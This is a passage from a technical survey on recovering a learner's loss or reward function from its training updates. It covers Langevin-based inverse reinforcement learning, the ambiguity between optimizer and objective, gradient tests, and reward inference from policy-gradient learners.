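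This is encouraging, but comparing the parameters one at a time doesn't test whether the method gets their combinations right. It is also unclear how local the gradients were. Under the reported starting distribution, a random starting point typically lies at least 11 units from any given α, and the kernel's width was 0.1, so almost all the weight would go to the nearest of the 100 points, which would still be far away. The method might do worse on a loss whose gradient changes over short distances, as a neural network's may. In a third experiment, they applied the method to a learner whose objective was an expected return.

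### How much data the method needs

The theorem of Krishnamurthy and Yin describes a limit that no observer reaches. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after k steps of size μ. They measure it by the *2-Wasserstein distance*, roughly how far one would have to move the samples to turn one distribution into the other. With suitable settings for the kernel and the starting distribution, the error is at most of the order of

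kμ√μ + e^(−kμ)

The first term comes from moving in discrete steps and accumulates over time. The second comes from the starting position of α and matters less the longer the algorithm runs. If the observer makes the steps a quarter as large and takes four times as many, the first term halves and the second stays the same. The observer can therefore make the total as small as desired by running the algorithm for long enough with small enough steps.

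A second theorem shows that, within a bounded region, enough data will make the average error of the reconstructed loss as small as desired, with high probability. The region has to be bounded because the logarithm of a density is unreliable where samples are scarce. The theorem's bound also contains a factor of e^(βT), where T is at least the highest loss in the region, so the guarantee weakens quickly if the region includes places where the loss is high.

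The guarantee also requires that the learners' gradients not become too small, that their updates vary enough to explore, and that the learners not stray too far. A learner that has converged makes tiny updates, so Snow and Krishnamurthy restart it when its gradient falls below a threshold. A very low threshold can describe a single uninterrupted run, but one term in the bound grows with the inverse square of the threshold. Federated training, in which many machines run gradient descent in parallel, fits the theory better because each machine's run counts as a restart.

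The number of parameters is a greater obstacle for neural networks. Snow and Krishnamurthy report that their bound depends exponentially on this number, so it gives no useful assurance for a network with even a few thousand parameters. The bound also doesn't cover the averaging version that handled 124 parameters.

Kernel estimates improve slowly in regions that the learners seldom visit. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) replaces the kernel with an exact formula. The gradient at α is the average gradient over all runs that pass through α at a given time, but the probability that a run passes through exactly that point is zero. *Malliavin calculus*, which studies how random paths respond to small changes in their noise, turns this average into a ratio of two ordinary averages over all the runs.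 The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. In a test with one parameter and the hidden loss x⁴/4 + x²/2, the method closely recovered the loss, up to an additive constant. However, the observer also received the second derivative of the loss along each run, which an ordinary record of updates doesn't contain.

### When the observer sees only distributions

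An observer might have the parameters of many runs at a few moments, but no record of which parameters came from which run. The observer then can't integrate individual updates, and can see only how the distribution of parameters changes over time.

If the observer knows that the process follows a gradient, the cloud can be enough to recover the loss L up to an additive constant and a scale factor. Suppose the runs take small gradient steps with added noise that has the same variance σ² in every direction. For a suitable loss, the cloud eventually settles into a *stationary distribution* with density proportional to exp(−2L/σ²), so the logarithm of the density is a scaled and shifted copy of L. Krishnamurthy and Yin's algorithm uses this fact to recover R from the samples of α.

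Without that knowledge, the stationary distribution tells us much less about the average motion. *Fingerprints of feedback cycles in stationary diffusions* (2026) explains that the distribution stays the same if we add any flow that carries as much density into each small region as out of it. For example, the loss ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) with equal noise in both directions produces a round distribution centred on zero. The distribution is the same if every run also circles the centre, at any speed. No loss could produce the circling, because it would have to decrease all the way round the circle and still return to its starting value.

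An observer also can't separate the loss L from the noise strength σ² using only the stationary distribution of runs. Doubling both leaves that distribution unchanged, though every run moves twice as fast. *Gradient-flow SDEs have unique transient population dynamics* (2025) shows that an observer who knows the process follows a gradient can identify both from how the distribution changes over time, provided it is not yet stationary.

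The noise in stochastic gradient descent is rarely the same in every direction, which causes another error. Chaudhari and Soatto defined a function Φ from the logarithm of the stationary distribution, as an observer would, and proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Suppose the loss is ½θ₁² + 2θ₂², which curves four times as sharply along θ₂, and the noise variance is also four times as large along θ₂. The stationary distribution is then equally wide along both axes, so the observer would infer a loss that is equally steep along both. An observer who saw the updates would avoid this mistake, because batch noise averages out and the mean update at each point is still −η∇L.

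Chaudhari and Soatto also argued that unequal noise makes training runs travel in loops. They trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular components in the movement of its weights. This evidence is indirect, since slow drift along a flat direction could produce similar correlations. Their theory also assumes that training has reached its stationary distribution, though they acknowledge that in practice deep networks train for only a few passes.

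A cloud of runs that is still changing gives more information, but how much depends on what the observer assumes. Nguyen and Malysheva (2026) prove in *Beyond Gradient Flow* that, under mild conditions, a pure gradient can explain any smooth sequence of distributions if the average motion may change over time. An observer who lets the loss vary during training can therefore always find a loss that fits, even if the runs actually circulate. In their simulations, a standard method that looks for the least movement between snapshots matched every snapshot but missed all of the circulation, however many samples it had.

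If a single fixed rule has to explain all the snapshots, an observer can detect some of the circulation, because rotating a cloud changes the direction it points unless the cloud is round. Nguyen and Malysheva show that for bell-shaped clouds of m parameters, an observer generally needs to see the cloud at m times, with a different shape at each, to detect every hidden flow that a polynomial can describe. A network with a million parameters would therefore require a million observations, and the observer would also have to know how fast the cloud was changing at each one. Nguyen and Malysheva also warn that when no fixed rule fits, the observer may be missing part of the state, such as an optimizer's stored momentum.

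Separate snapshots can also hide rotation, because an elongated cloud looks the same after half a turn. A process that follows a gradient without rotating can therefore produce the same snapshots as one that makes exactly half a turn between snapshots. An observer who knows that the process follows a gradient can rule out the rotation. Anyone else needs more frequent snapshots. Taking them twice as often would show this cloud after a quarter turn, but would still miss a rotation twice as fast.

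## Separating the optimizer from the objective, and updates that follow no objective

An observer who knows that a process is gradient descent at a constant learning rate can recover its loss up to a positive factor and an additive constant. Without that knowledge, the observer has to infer the optimizer along with the loss, and the updates may not follow the gradient of any loss. Calculations below without a cited source are original to this report.

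### One update rule, many losses

The rule θ′ = 0.9θ has planning explanations, which differ in how much the planner cares about the future. It has just as many explanations in which the process uses only the slope at its current position:

| Objective | Slope | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| θ²/2 | θ | Descent at rate 0.1 |
| θ² | 2θ | Descent at rate 0.05 |
| −θ²/2 | −θ | Ascent at rate 0.1 |
| θ² + θ⁴ | 2θ + 4θ³ | Descent at rate 0.05/(1 + 2θ²) |

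The objective θ² is θ²/2 on another scale, and −θ²/2 is θ²/2 upside down, but θ² + θ⁴ is a different function. Between θ = 1 and θ = 2 it rises tenfold, while θ²/2 rises fourfold. This difference doesn't show in the updates because the optimizer uses a smaller learning rate where the loss is steeper, about 0.017 at θ = 1 and 0.006 at θ = 2. Such an optimizer is plausible, since Adam also scales its steps down where gradients have been large.

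Any loss whose slope L′(θ) has the same sign as θ will fit the updates, because the observer can set the learning rate to 0.1θ/L′(θ). The loss could be almost flat on one side of zero and very steep on the other. If the rate can vary freely, the updates show only that the loss decreases as θ moves towards zero from either side.

An optimizer that always multiplies θ by 0.9, regardless of its loss, is compatible with any loss. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about agents, with an optimizer in place of the behavioural model. Programmers often use updates very close to this multiplication.

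### Penalties inside and outside the loss

*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction λ at each step, on top of the gradient step:

θ′ = (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

Here f is the loss and α the learning rate. Weight decay stops parameters from growing too large, which often helps a model on new data. Programmers can also add an *L2 penalty* to the loss, ½c times the sum of the squared parameters. The gradient of this penalty is cθ, so plain gradient descent subtracts an extra αcθ at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two methods produce identical updates if c = λ/α.

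With a constant loss and a weight decay of 0.1, the update rule is θ′ = 0.9θ. One programmer might describe this process as having no objective and an optimizer that shrinks parameters, while another might call it plain gradient descent on θ²/2. Both descriptions give the same parameters at every step.

The two methods are not equivalent under Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, but it does not divide weight decay applied outside the loss. Suppose for simplicity that the divisors stay fixed at 10 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, and that α = 0.1. A penalty with c = 0.1 then shrinks θ₁ by 0.1 per cent per step and θ₂ by 1 per cent, while a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks both by 1 per cent. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no value of c makes the two methods agree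 unless all the divisors are equal. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum.

An observer who knows that the optimizer is Adam can therefore tell a standard L2 penalty from weight decay. The ambiguity returns if the penalty can have a different coefficient for each parameter. In the example, the penalty 0.05(10θ₁² + θ₂²) has the same effect as the weight decay, because the larger coefficient on θ₁² cancels the division by 10. Loshchilov and Hutter give the general formula for fixed divisors. Adam's actual divisors change at every step, so a matching penalty would have to change with them.

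Decay can still affect the objective when it is applied outside the loss. In *Cautious Weight Decay*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study AdamW, the version of Adam that applies decay this way. Their analysis suggests that AdamW minimizes the original loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the size of every parameter, where λ is now the decay per unit of learning rate. Roughly, Adam's steps are at most about as large as the learning rate η, and the decay is ηλ|θ|, so at |θ| = 1/λ the decay cancels even a full step outwards. With λ = 0.1, no parameter would settle beyond ±10. They don't prove that AdamW converges to such a solution. They also propose applying decay only to parameters that the optimizer's own step is already shrinking, and show that this version optimizes the original loss.

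Language model training contains a similar choice. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. The simplest policy gradient method raises the average of p over all questions. *GRPO*, a popular alternative, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this division changes the objective, even though designers usually justify such adjustments as ways to make the updates less noisy, which would seem to make them part of the optimizer. With many samples per question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it makes the expected update the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p.

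The division multiplies the update for a question by 2 if p = 0.5, but by about 10 if p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. We can describe this as raising the average of p with a learning rate that varies between questions, or as raising the arcsine average with a constant rate. Both descriptions imply the same best model for a single question, but they may not for several. A model that answers one question correctly 98 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time has a lower average p than one that scores 65 per cent on both, but a higher arcsine average (2.01 against 1.88). Davis and Recht point out that all these objectives have the same optimum if a model can learn to answer every question correctly.

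### Any loss that falls is a candidate

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that any rule that lowers a loss is steepest descent on that loss under some metric. A metric M is a positive definite matrix that defines distance in parameter space, and the steepest descent direction under M is −M⁻¹∇L. Let g be the update and y = −∇L the ordinary downhill direction. If y·g > 0, meaning that the angle between g and y is less than 90 degrees, we can set M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ, where the vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying M by g removes every uᵢ term and leaves y, so g = M⁻¹y. For updates of finite size, the theorem also requires a small enough learning rate. If the update is perpendicular to the gradient, no metric makes it steepest descent.

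If the metric is unknown and can vary from point to point, the updates therefore rule out only the losses that don't fall along them. With one parameter, a metric is a positive number at each point, and θ′ = 0.9θ is steepest descent on θ² + θ⁴ under the metric 20 + 40θ². With two parameters that both shrink by a tenth at each step, any loss that slopes downwards along every straight line into the origin is a candidate. Saying that a process is steepest descent on L under some metric thus means only that the process lowers L. To narrow down the loss further, an observer needs independent information about the metric.

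### Whether simplicity or the code settles the split

Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that simplicity could identify a person's reward, partly because the shortest description of human behaviour may not contain one. Training a large network is a more favourable case, because each update may consist of a billion numbers, all computed from the gradient of a single function. The shortest program for the update rule very probably calculates that function, or something close to it, and then differentiates it. A degenerate decomposition would need the same program plus a wrapper. For θ′ = 0.9θ, the rule alone is still shorter than a description that includes an objective, as it was when the alternative was a planner.

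An observer with the code can see whether the updates are computed through a loss, and doesn't have to search for the shortest program. But when two splits into optimizer and objective give the same updates, their code is usually about equally short. PyTorch's *SGD*, the documentation for a standard gradient descent routine, lists an option called "maximize" that reverses the sign of the gradient, so a programmer can either descend L or switch on this option and ascend −L. It also lists an option called "weight_decay", labelled "L2 penalty". Under plain gradient descent, setting this option to 0.1 is equivalent to adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and either takes a few characters of code.

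The reversed sign matters less for a training process than for a person, because a training process has no preferences that someone could misidentify. Saying that it lowers L is equivalent to saying that it raises −L.

The choice between an L2 penalty and weight decay has slightly more content, because replacing the loss and keeping the optimizer would remove the penalty but not the weight decay. An experimenter with the code could try this, but the result would depend on where the programmer had put the term. Moving the term between the loss and the optimizer would change that result without changing any update in the original run.

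Training code may also contain no loss function. For example, a programmer can minimize ½(w − 3)² with one line that repeatedly adds 0.1 × (3 − w) to w. In policy gradient methods, the quantity labeled "loss" in the code does not measure performance, and a GRPO program need not contain an arcsine. Someone who reads such code learns the exact update rule but still has to work out whether it follows the gradient of any function.

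### Testing for a gradient

The test uses the *Jacobian* of the updates, a table of how fast each component of the update changes as each parameter changes. If the update is −η∇L, the effect of θ₂ on the update to θ₁ is −η times the second derivative of L with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The effect of θ₁ on the update to θ₂ is the same except for the order of differentiation, which makes no difference for smooth functions. The Jacobian of a gradient is therefore symmetric. If two mirror-image entries differ, no function has these updates as its gradient. If the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, such a function exists there.

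*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020; revised October 2026) applied this test to a common shortcut in reinforcement learning. To raise the discounted return, a policy gradient method should multiply the part of the update from step t by γᵗ. All eight popular algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed left this factor out, and only one of the eight papers pointed out the omission. Researchers had wondered for years whether the resulting updates followed the gradient of some other objective.

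Their counterexample has two decisions. In state 1 the agent moves on to state 2 with probability σ(θ₁), and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. In state 2 it earns 1 with probability σ(θ₂) and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and σ′ is its slope. Without the factor γᵗ, the expected update is

F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂))

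The first component contains γ because the reward is one step away from state 1. The second should also contain γ, since the agent reaches state 2 one step into the episode, but the shortcut omits it. The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). If γ is below 1, these derivatives differ everywhere. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 with γ = 0.9, they are about 0.056 and 0.063. F is therefore not the gradient of any function, even within a small region.

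It would be easy to conclude that this training process has no objective. But the undiscounted return is J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the probability of earning the reward, and its gradient is (σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)). Comparing the two gives a step that is original to this report:

F = diag(γ, 1)∇J

The matrix diag(γ, 1) multiplies the first component by γ and leaves the second alone. For γ > 0 it is positive definite, so F is steepest ascent on the undiscounted return under a fixed and very simple metric. In effect, θ₁ has a slightly lower learning rate than θ₂, and small enough steps always raise J. (With γ = 0 the matrix has no inverse and θ₁ never moves, although J still rises through θ₂.)

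The asymmetry disappears if we change units and record θ₁/√γ in place of θ₁, which makes the same process exact gradient ascent on J. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) notes that, in general, the Jacobian depends on the coordinates. The test therefore shows whether the updates are a plain gradient in the observer's coordinates, which is a narrower question than whether they consistently raise or lower some quantity. The revised version of Nota and Thomas also notes that updates can increase an objective without being its gradient in the ordinary sense.

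The shortcut doesn't always raise the return. In another of their examples, γ = 0 and a single parameter θ sets the probability p = σ(θ) that the agent chooses action a₁ rather than a₂ in every state. The agent makes two choices that matter:

| Choice | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then 100 a little later | 2, then −100 a little later |

Choosing a₁ is better by any sensible standard. With γ = 0 the update ignores the later rewards but still gives both choices full weight, so the second choice's contribution outweighs the first's. The expected update is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for 0 < p < 1, so p falls towards zero. The discounted return, which with γ = 0 is just the first reward, and the undiscounted return then fall towards their worst possible values, −1 and −99 respectively.

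With one parameter there are no mirror-image entries to compare, so these updates pass the test automatically. They are the gradient of 1 − 2p, the expected sum of the two immediate rewards. This process follows an exact gradient but makes both returns as bad as they can be, while the process with two parameters steadily raises the return without following any gradient. To know whether training improves a particular quantity, an observer has to check that quantity directly.

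### Updates that go round in circles

Some updates don't descend any objective, whichever metric is used. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) studies training in which several networks each descend their own loss. In a *generative adversarial network*, for example, one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. The paper's smallest example has two players with one parameter each. The first adjusts x to lower xy, and the second adjusts y to lower −xy. With very small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the point (x, y) circles the origin and x² + y² never changes. In the Jacobian, the effect of y on the update to x is −1 and the effect of x on the update to y is 1.

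A loss cannot decrease all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, so no loss satisfies Shoji and colleagues' condition.

An update that rotates can still descend an objective. If both parameters also shrink, so that x changes at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y, the point spirals into the origin. The Jacobian is still asymmetric, but x² + y² decreases along the whole path, and there is a metric under which the spiral is steepest descent on that function. Shoji and colleagues calculated such metrics numerically for a linear system of this type.

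Letcher and colleagues split any Jacobian into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric one, where mirror-image entries are negatives of each other. If the Jacobian has only a symmetric part, the players together descend a single function, even though each has its own loss. If it has only an antisymmetric part, the motion conserves a quantity, as in the circle example. Most games have both parts, and asymmetry alone doesn't determine whether the motion settles down.

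Rotation can also occur within a single network. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) train a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so that the product w₁w₂ matches a target s. Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − w₁w₂). When they reverse the sign of the second rate, the resulting rule is not the gradient of any function.

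It also keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, since the changes in the two squares cancel. With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.5, the weights move around a circle where their product never exceeds 0.25, and the error s − w₁w₂ rises and falls forever. If w₁ starts at 2 and w₂ at 0.1, the error first rises from 0.8 to about 3, then falls to zero as the weights reach a solution on the far side of the circle.

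Ninou and colleagues present the endless cycles as an exception to the claim that effective learning rules are steepest descent under some metric. Shoji and colleagues call a rule effective if it lowers the loss over some period, even if the loss rises temporarily, and they apply their theorem to the loss averaged over that period. The learning rule meets this definition in the run that starts at 2 and 0.1, if the period is long enough, but not in the run that starts at 0.5 and 0.5, because that run keeps returning to its starting error. Whether the rule counts as effective therefore depends on where training starts.

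Real training takes steps of finite size, which changes how the two players move. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that they move ever further from the origin if both update at the same time, and that they stay within bounds but never converge if they take turns. With simultaneous updates and a learning rate of 0.1, x² + y² grows by 1 per cent per step, entirely because of the size of the steps. Neither player is trying to increase x² + y², though an observer who saw it grow might propose it as the objective. Each update is perpendicular to the gradient of x² + y², so it isn't steepest ascent on that function under any metric.

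An ordinary loss can also explain the circle. When a ball rolls without friction in a bowl of height ½y², its position y changes at the rate x, its velocity, and x changes at the rate −y. These are the two players' equations. An observer who recorded x and y but didn't know which were parameters could not tell two players with opposite losses from one parameter y that descends ½y² with frictionless momentum x. To rule out the second explanation, the observer would have to know that x is a parameter and not part of the optimizer's stored state.

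The circle is still optimal for a planner whose reward merely restates the updates. Here that reward is −[(u + y)² + (v − x)²], where u and v are the rates at which the planner changes x and y. A reward like this can be written for any update rule, so we learn nothing about the circle from knowing that it is optimal for some reward. It is informative about these updates, however, that no loss falls at every point of the circle.

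## Inferring a reward by watching a reinforcement learner improve

An observer who wants to know a reinforcement learner's reward function R must first infer how the expected return J changes with the learner's parameters θ, and then infer R from J, which depends on it. The parameters determine the learner's policy. If the learner follows the *policy gradient*, each update moves θ in the direction that raises J(θ) fastest, so the observer can make the first inference as with any other objective. Krishnamurthy and Yin's third experiment was of this kind. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

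The second inference is a linear problem. Let d(s, a, s′) be the expected number of times the learner makes the transition (s, a, s′), with later occurrences discounted. J is then the sum of d(s, a, s′)R(s, a, s′) over all transitions. The parameters θ affect d but not R, so a change in the reward leaves every update the same if the change's contribution to this sum doesn't vary with θ.

### Shaping and the policy gradient

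Potential shaping is a change of this kind. It lowers the return of every path from s₀ by Φ(s₀), so the expected return becomes J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)]. The learner doesn't control where it starts, so the last term is constant and the gradient stays the same. Two learners that follow exact policy gradients from the same starting parameters, one with the original reward and one with the shaped reward, will make identical updates throughout training.

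Suppose a learner in the example with states A and B has one parameter p, the probability that its next state is B, whichever state it is in. It starts in A, and γ = 0.9. From the second step on, it is in B with probability p. With a reward of 1 for each step begun in B, the expected return is J = p(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9p. The shaped reward from the earlier table gives 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back, so the expected reward on the first step is 9p. On every later step the two moves are equally likely, so the expected reward is zero and J is again 9p. If the learner starts in B, J is 1 + 9p under the original reward and 9p − 9 under the shaped one. These differ by Φ(B) = 10, but both have a slope of 9 in p. An observer therefore can't tell from the updates whether the learner is rewarded for being in B or for getting there.

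By contrast, adding a function of the parameters to a loss did change the updates of gradient descent. Φ here depends instead on where the learner is in its environment.

Shaping also cancels out of the average update at each decision separately. *REINFORCE*, the simplest policy gradient method, multiplies ∇log π(a|s) for each action by the return that followed. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s) whichever action the learner took. The average of ∇log π(a|s) over the learner's own actions is zero, so subtracting any function of the state from the return leaves the average update unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives this short proof for the undiscounted case. The same argument applies to the shortcut that Nota and Thomas studied, in which the updates may not follow any gradient.

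Individual updates can still differ. If the learner starts in B and stays there, its return is 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, so REINFORCE makes a large update under the original reward and none under the shaped one. An observer who saw the learner's experience alongside each update could tell the two rewards apart. However, programmers usually subtract a *baseline* b(s) from the return to reduce noise. The shaped reward with baseline b gives the same updates as the original reward with baseline b + Φ, so an observer who doesn't know the baseline can't identify the potential.

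The cancellation depends on how runs end. If a time limit cuts each run off after T steps, the shaped return also contains γᵀΦ(s_T), so the learner can raise its return by finishing in a state with high potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must therefore be zero in the last state, including when a time limit ends the run.

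### Inverting a soft policy improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem of inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning. In the paper's example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches Alice learn a traditional board game from her Japanese grandfather. Bob sees her strategy improve and tries to work out the rules well enough to beat both of them. Alice's early mistakes may help him by showing what to avoid.

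Their method assumes that the learner makes *soft policy improvements*. It calculates the value Q(s, a) of each action under its current policy π₁, including entropy bonuses with weight α, and then adopts a new policy π₂ with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The observer knows both policies, α, γ and the transition probabilities. Taking logarithms shows that α log π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) plus an unknown function of the state. Adding a function of the state to Q has the same effect as shaping the reward, so the observer can treat α log π₂ as the action values for a shaped reward and solve for that reward:

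r(s, a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁‖π₂)]

The last term is the expected *KL divergence* between the two policies in the next state, which measures how much the policies differ there. Jacq and colleagues prove that r differs from the true reward only by shaping.

When the learner stops improving, the two policies are the same and the formula reduces to α log π, which is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives with v = 0. Watching the learner therefore doesn't narrow the class of compatible rewards, but it lets the observer identify the class before training ends. In the example with A and B, a learner with α = 1 that starts by choosing at random will head for B 71 per cent of the time after one improvement. The formula then gives −0.25 for heading to B and −1.15 for heading to A, from either state. This is the short-sighted reward inferred from the finished policy, plus about 0.09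 for every action.

An observer who knows that the true reward depends only on the state can infer it more precisely. Jacq and colleagues split r into a state-only reward and a shaping term. In a deterministic environment, this split recovers the true reward up to a constant. In the example, it correctly gives B a reward 1 higher than A.

They tested the formula in a small grid world, where the observer saw a random policy that scored −19.7 and its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 steps from each policy, and most of the learners used some other algorithm. The observer also assumed that α was 0.7 when it was 0.3, but this error alone only rescales the reward, because r is proportional to α.

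| Learner's algorithm | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots that learned with *PPO*, a widely used policy gradient method. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks and −0.99 on the fourth, a one-legged hopper. They suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that their method inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

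These scores measure how well an agent performs after training on the inferred reward. They are good evidence that the reward is useful in the same environment, but they can't show which reward in the class the learner had.

### A least-squares formula for gradient learners

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the learner follows the policy gradient. Their learner need not improve at every step, since a gradient step that is too large can make a policy worse. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features, such as the distance a robot has moved, and only the weights ω are unknown. If ψ(θ) lists the expected discounted total of each feature, then J(θ) = ω·ψ(θ), and the update at step t is

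Δₜ = αₜ∇ψₜω

Here αₜ is the learning rate and ∇ψₜ is a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Its entries show how much each parameter affects each feature's expected total, and the observer can estimate them from the learner's behaviour. The weights that best fit all the updates are

ω̂ = (Σαₜ²∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ)⁻¹ Σαₜ∇ψₜᵀΔₜ

This formula works only if the matrix in brackets has an inverse. Ramponi and colleagues ensure this by assuming that Σαₜ∇ψₜ has *full column rank*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

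Their full algorithm, LOGEL, is for an observer who sees only what the learner does. It first estimates the parameters at each stage of training by *behavioural cloning*, which finds the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. It then guesses the learning rates, solves for the weights, uses these weights to improve the learning rates, and repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing.

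As with gradient descent on a loss, an observer who doesn't know the learning rates can't recover the scale of the reward, because only the product αₜω affects an update. LOGEL requires the rates to be positive, which fixes the sign of the weights but not their size. Ramponi and colleagues normalize the inferred and true weights before comparing them.

### What the full-rank condition rules out

The formula gives a single answer, apparently without the ambiguity of shaping. The full-rank condition explains why. Suppose that some combination of the features, with weights w, is a shaping term:

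w·φ(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Suppose nonzero weights w combine the features into a shaping term with potential Φ. The term's expected discounted total is −E[Φ(s₀)] under every policy, so ∇ψₜw = 0 at every update. The matrix in brackets then maps w to zero and has no inverse, so the condition can hold only if no combination of the features is a shaping term. The observer removes the ambiguity by choosing such features, not by watching the updates.

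For example, suppose the observer of A and B uses two features. The first equals 1 for each step begun in B, and the second equals 9 for moving to B and −9 for leaving. Both have an expected total of 9p if the learner starts in A, so the two columns of ∇ψ are identical. The updates determine the sum of the two weights but not the individual weights. If the observer drops the second feature, the formula gives a unique answer, which is correct only if the learner has no reward for arriving.

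A constant reward is also a shaping term, with a constant potential, and the features in LOGEL's grid world seem able to represent one. The grid has five areas with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and each area has a feature that is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The features add up to 1 in every cell, so adding the same number to all five weights leaves the exact gradient unchanged and the full-rank condition fails. A matrix estimated from samples may still have an inverse, but only because of sampling error. Ramponi and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights when the matrix has no inverse or nearly lacks one. With that penalty, the estimated weights in this grid would average zero. The true weights average −0.4, so the error would be small, which makes the grid a weak test of whether the method finds the right constant.

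Their error bounds reflect the same problem. One of them is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, so it becomes very loose if some combination of features is almost a shaping term. It also includes an error from estimating ∇ψ, which more trajectories at each stage can remove but more updates can't. This error did not seem to matter in the experiments. When the observer knew the policy parameters, it could recover the weights from a single update with enough trajectories, or from several updates with only five trajectories of 20 steps each.

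Ramponi and colleagues then compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' method on four learners in the same grid, this time with estimated parameters. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four, including a Q-learner. The older method failed on the policy gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. On simulated robots, LOGEL found a good reward for the hopper, where the older method failed. But LOGEL had only two features for the hopper, the distance moved and the squared size of the action. Since the scale of the reward doesn't matter, LOGEL only had to find the ratio of their weights, while the older method had to fit a neural network. The comparison therefore doesn't show which assumption about the learner is better.

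### Rewards without known features

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the features are known and use a neural network to represent the reward for reaching each state. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE with a small, known learning rate, and that the observer sees all the learner's states and actions.

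The learner's policy changes after every run, so the observer has too little data to clone each policy separately. Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive runs into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. They then train the reward network so that the rewards, multiplied by the gradients of the cloned policies, reproduce the change in parameters from one bundle to the next. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. Their theoretical guarantee reflects this trade-off, but it is not very informative for their own experiment. With a discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15 runs, it gives no information unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in probability.

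Cloning has its own identifiability problem because many settings of a network's weights give the same policy. The difference between two cloned networks may therefore not resemble the learner's actual update. Sivakumar and colleagues try to limit this problem by using only the last layer of weights.

They tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere, using 5,000 runs of 15 steps. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the original learner. The result fell to 46.9 when the cloned network had 32 hidden units instead of the learner's 16, though networks with 8 or 24 did as well as the original. Across ten repetitions, the inferred rewards varied most in the squares the learner seldom visited.

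The paper's update rule also affects what the observer can identify. It multiplies ∇log π by the reward for the next state alone, where REINFORCE normally uses the whole return. A learner that follows this rule is short-sighted, and shaping would change its updates because later rewards would no longer cancel the potential of the next state. Observers who applied the rule to a learner that does plan ahead would include the value of future states in their estimate of the immediate reward.

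### Learners with an unknown algorithm

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer without knowing the learner's update rule. Their weakest assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, which means that its average shortfall compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which actions are best by predicting that the learner will repeat its last action in each state. But they prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward, because a learner that happened to choose the best action from the start would have no regret under many different rewards.

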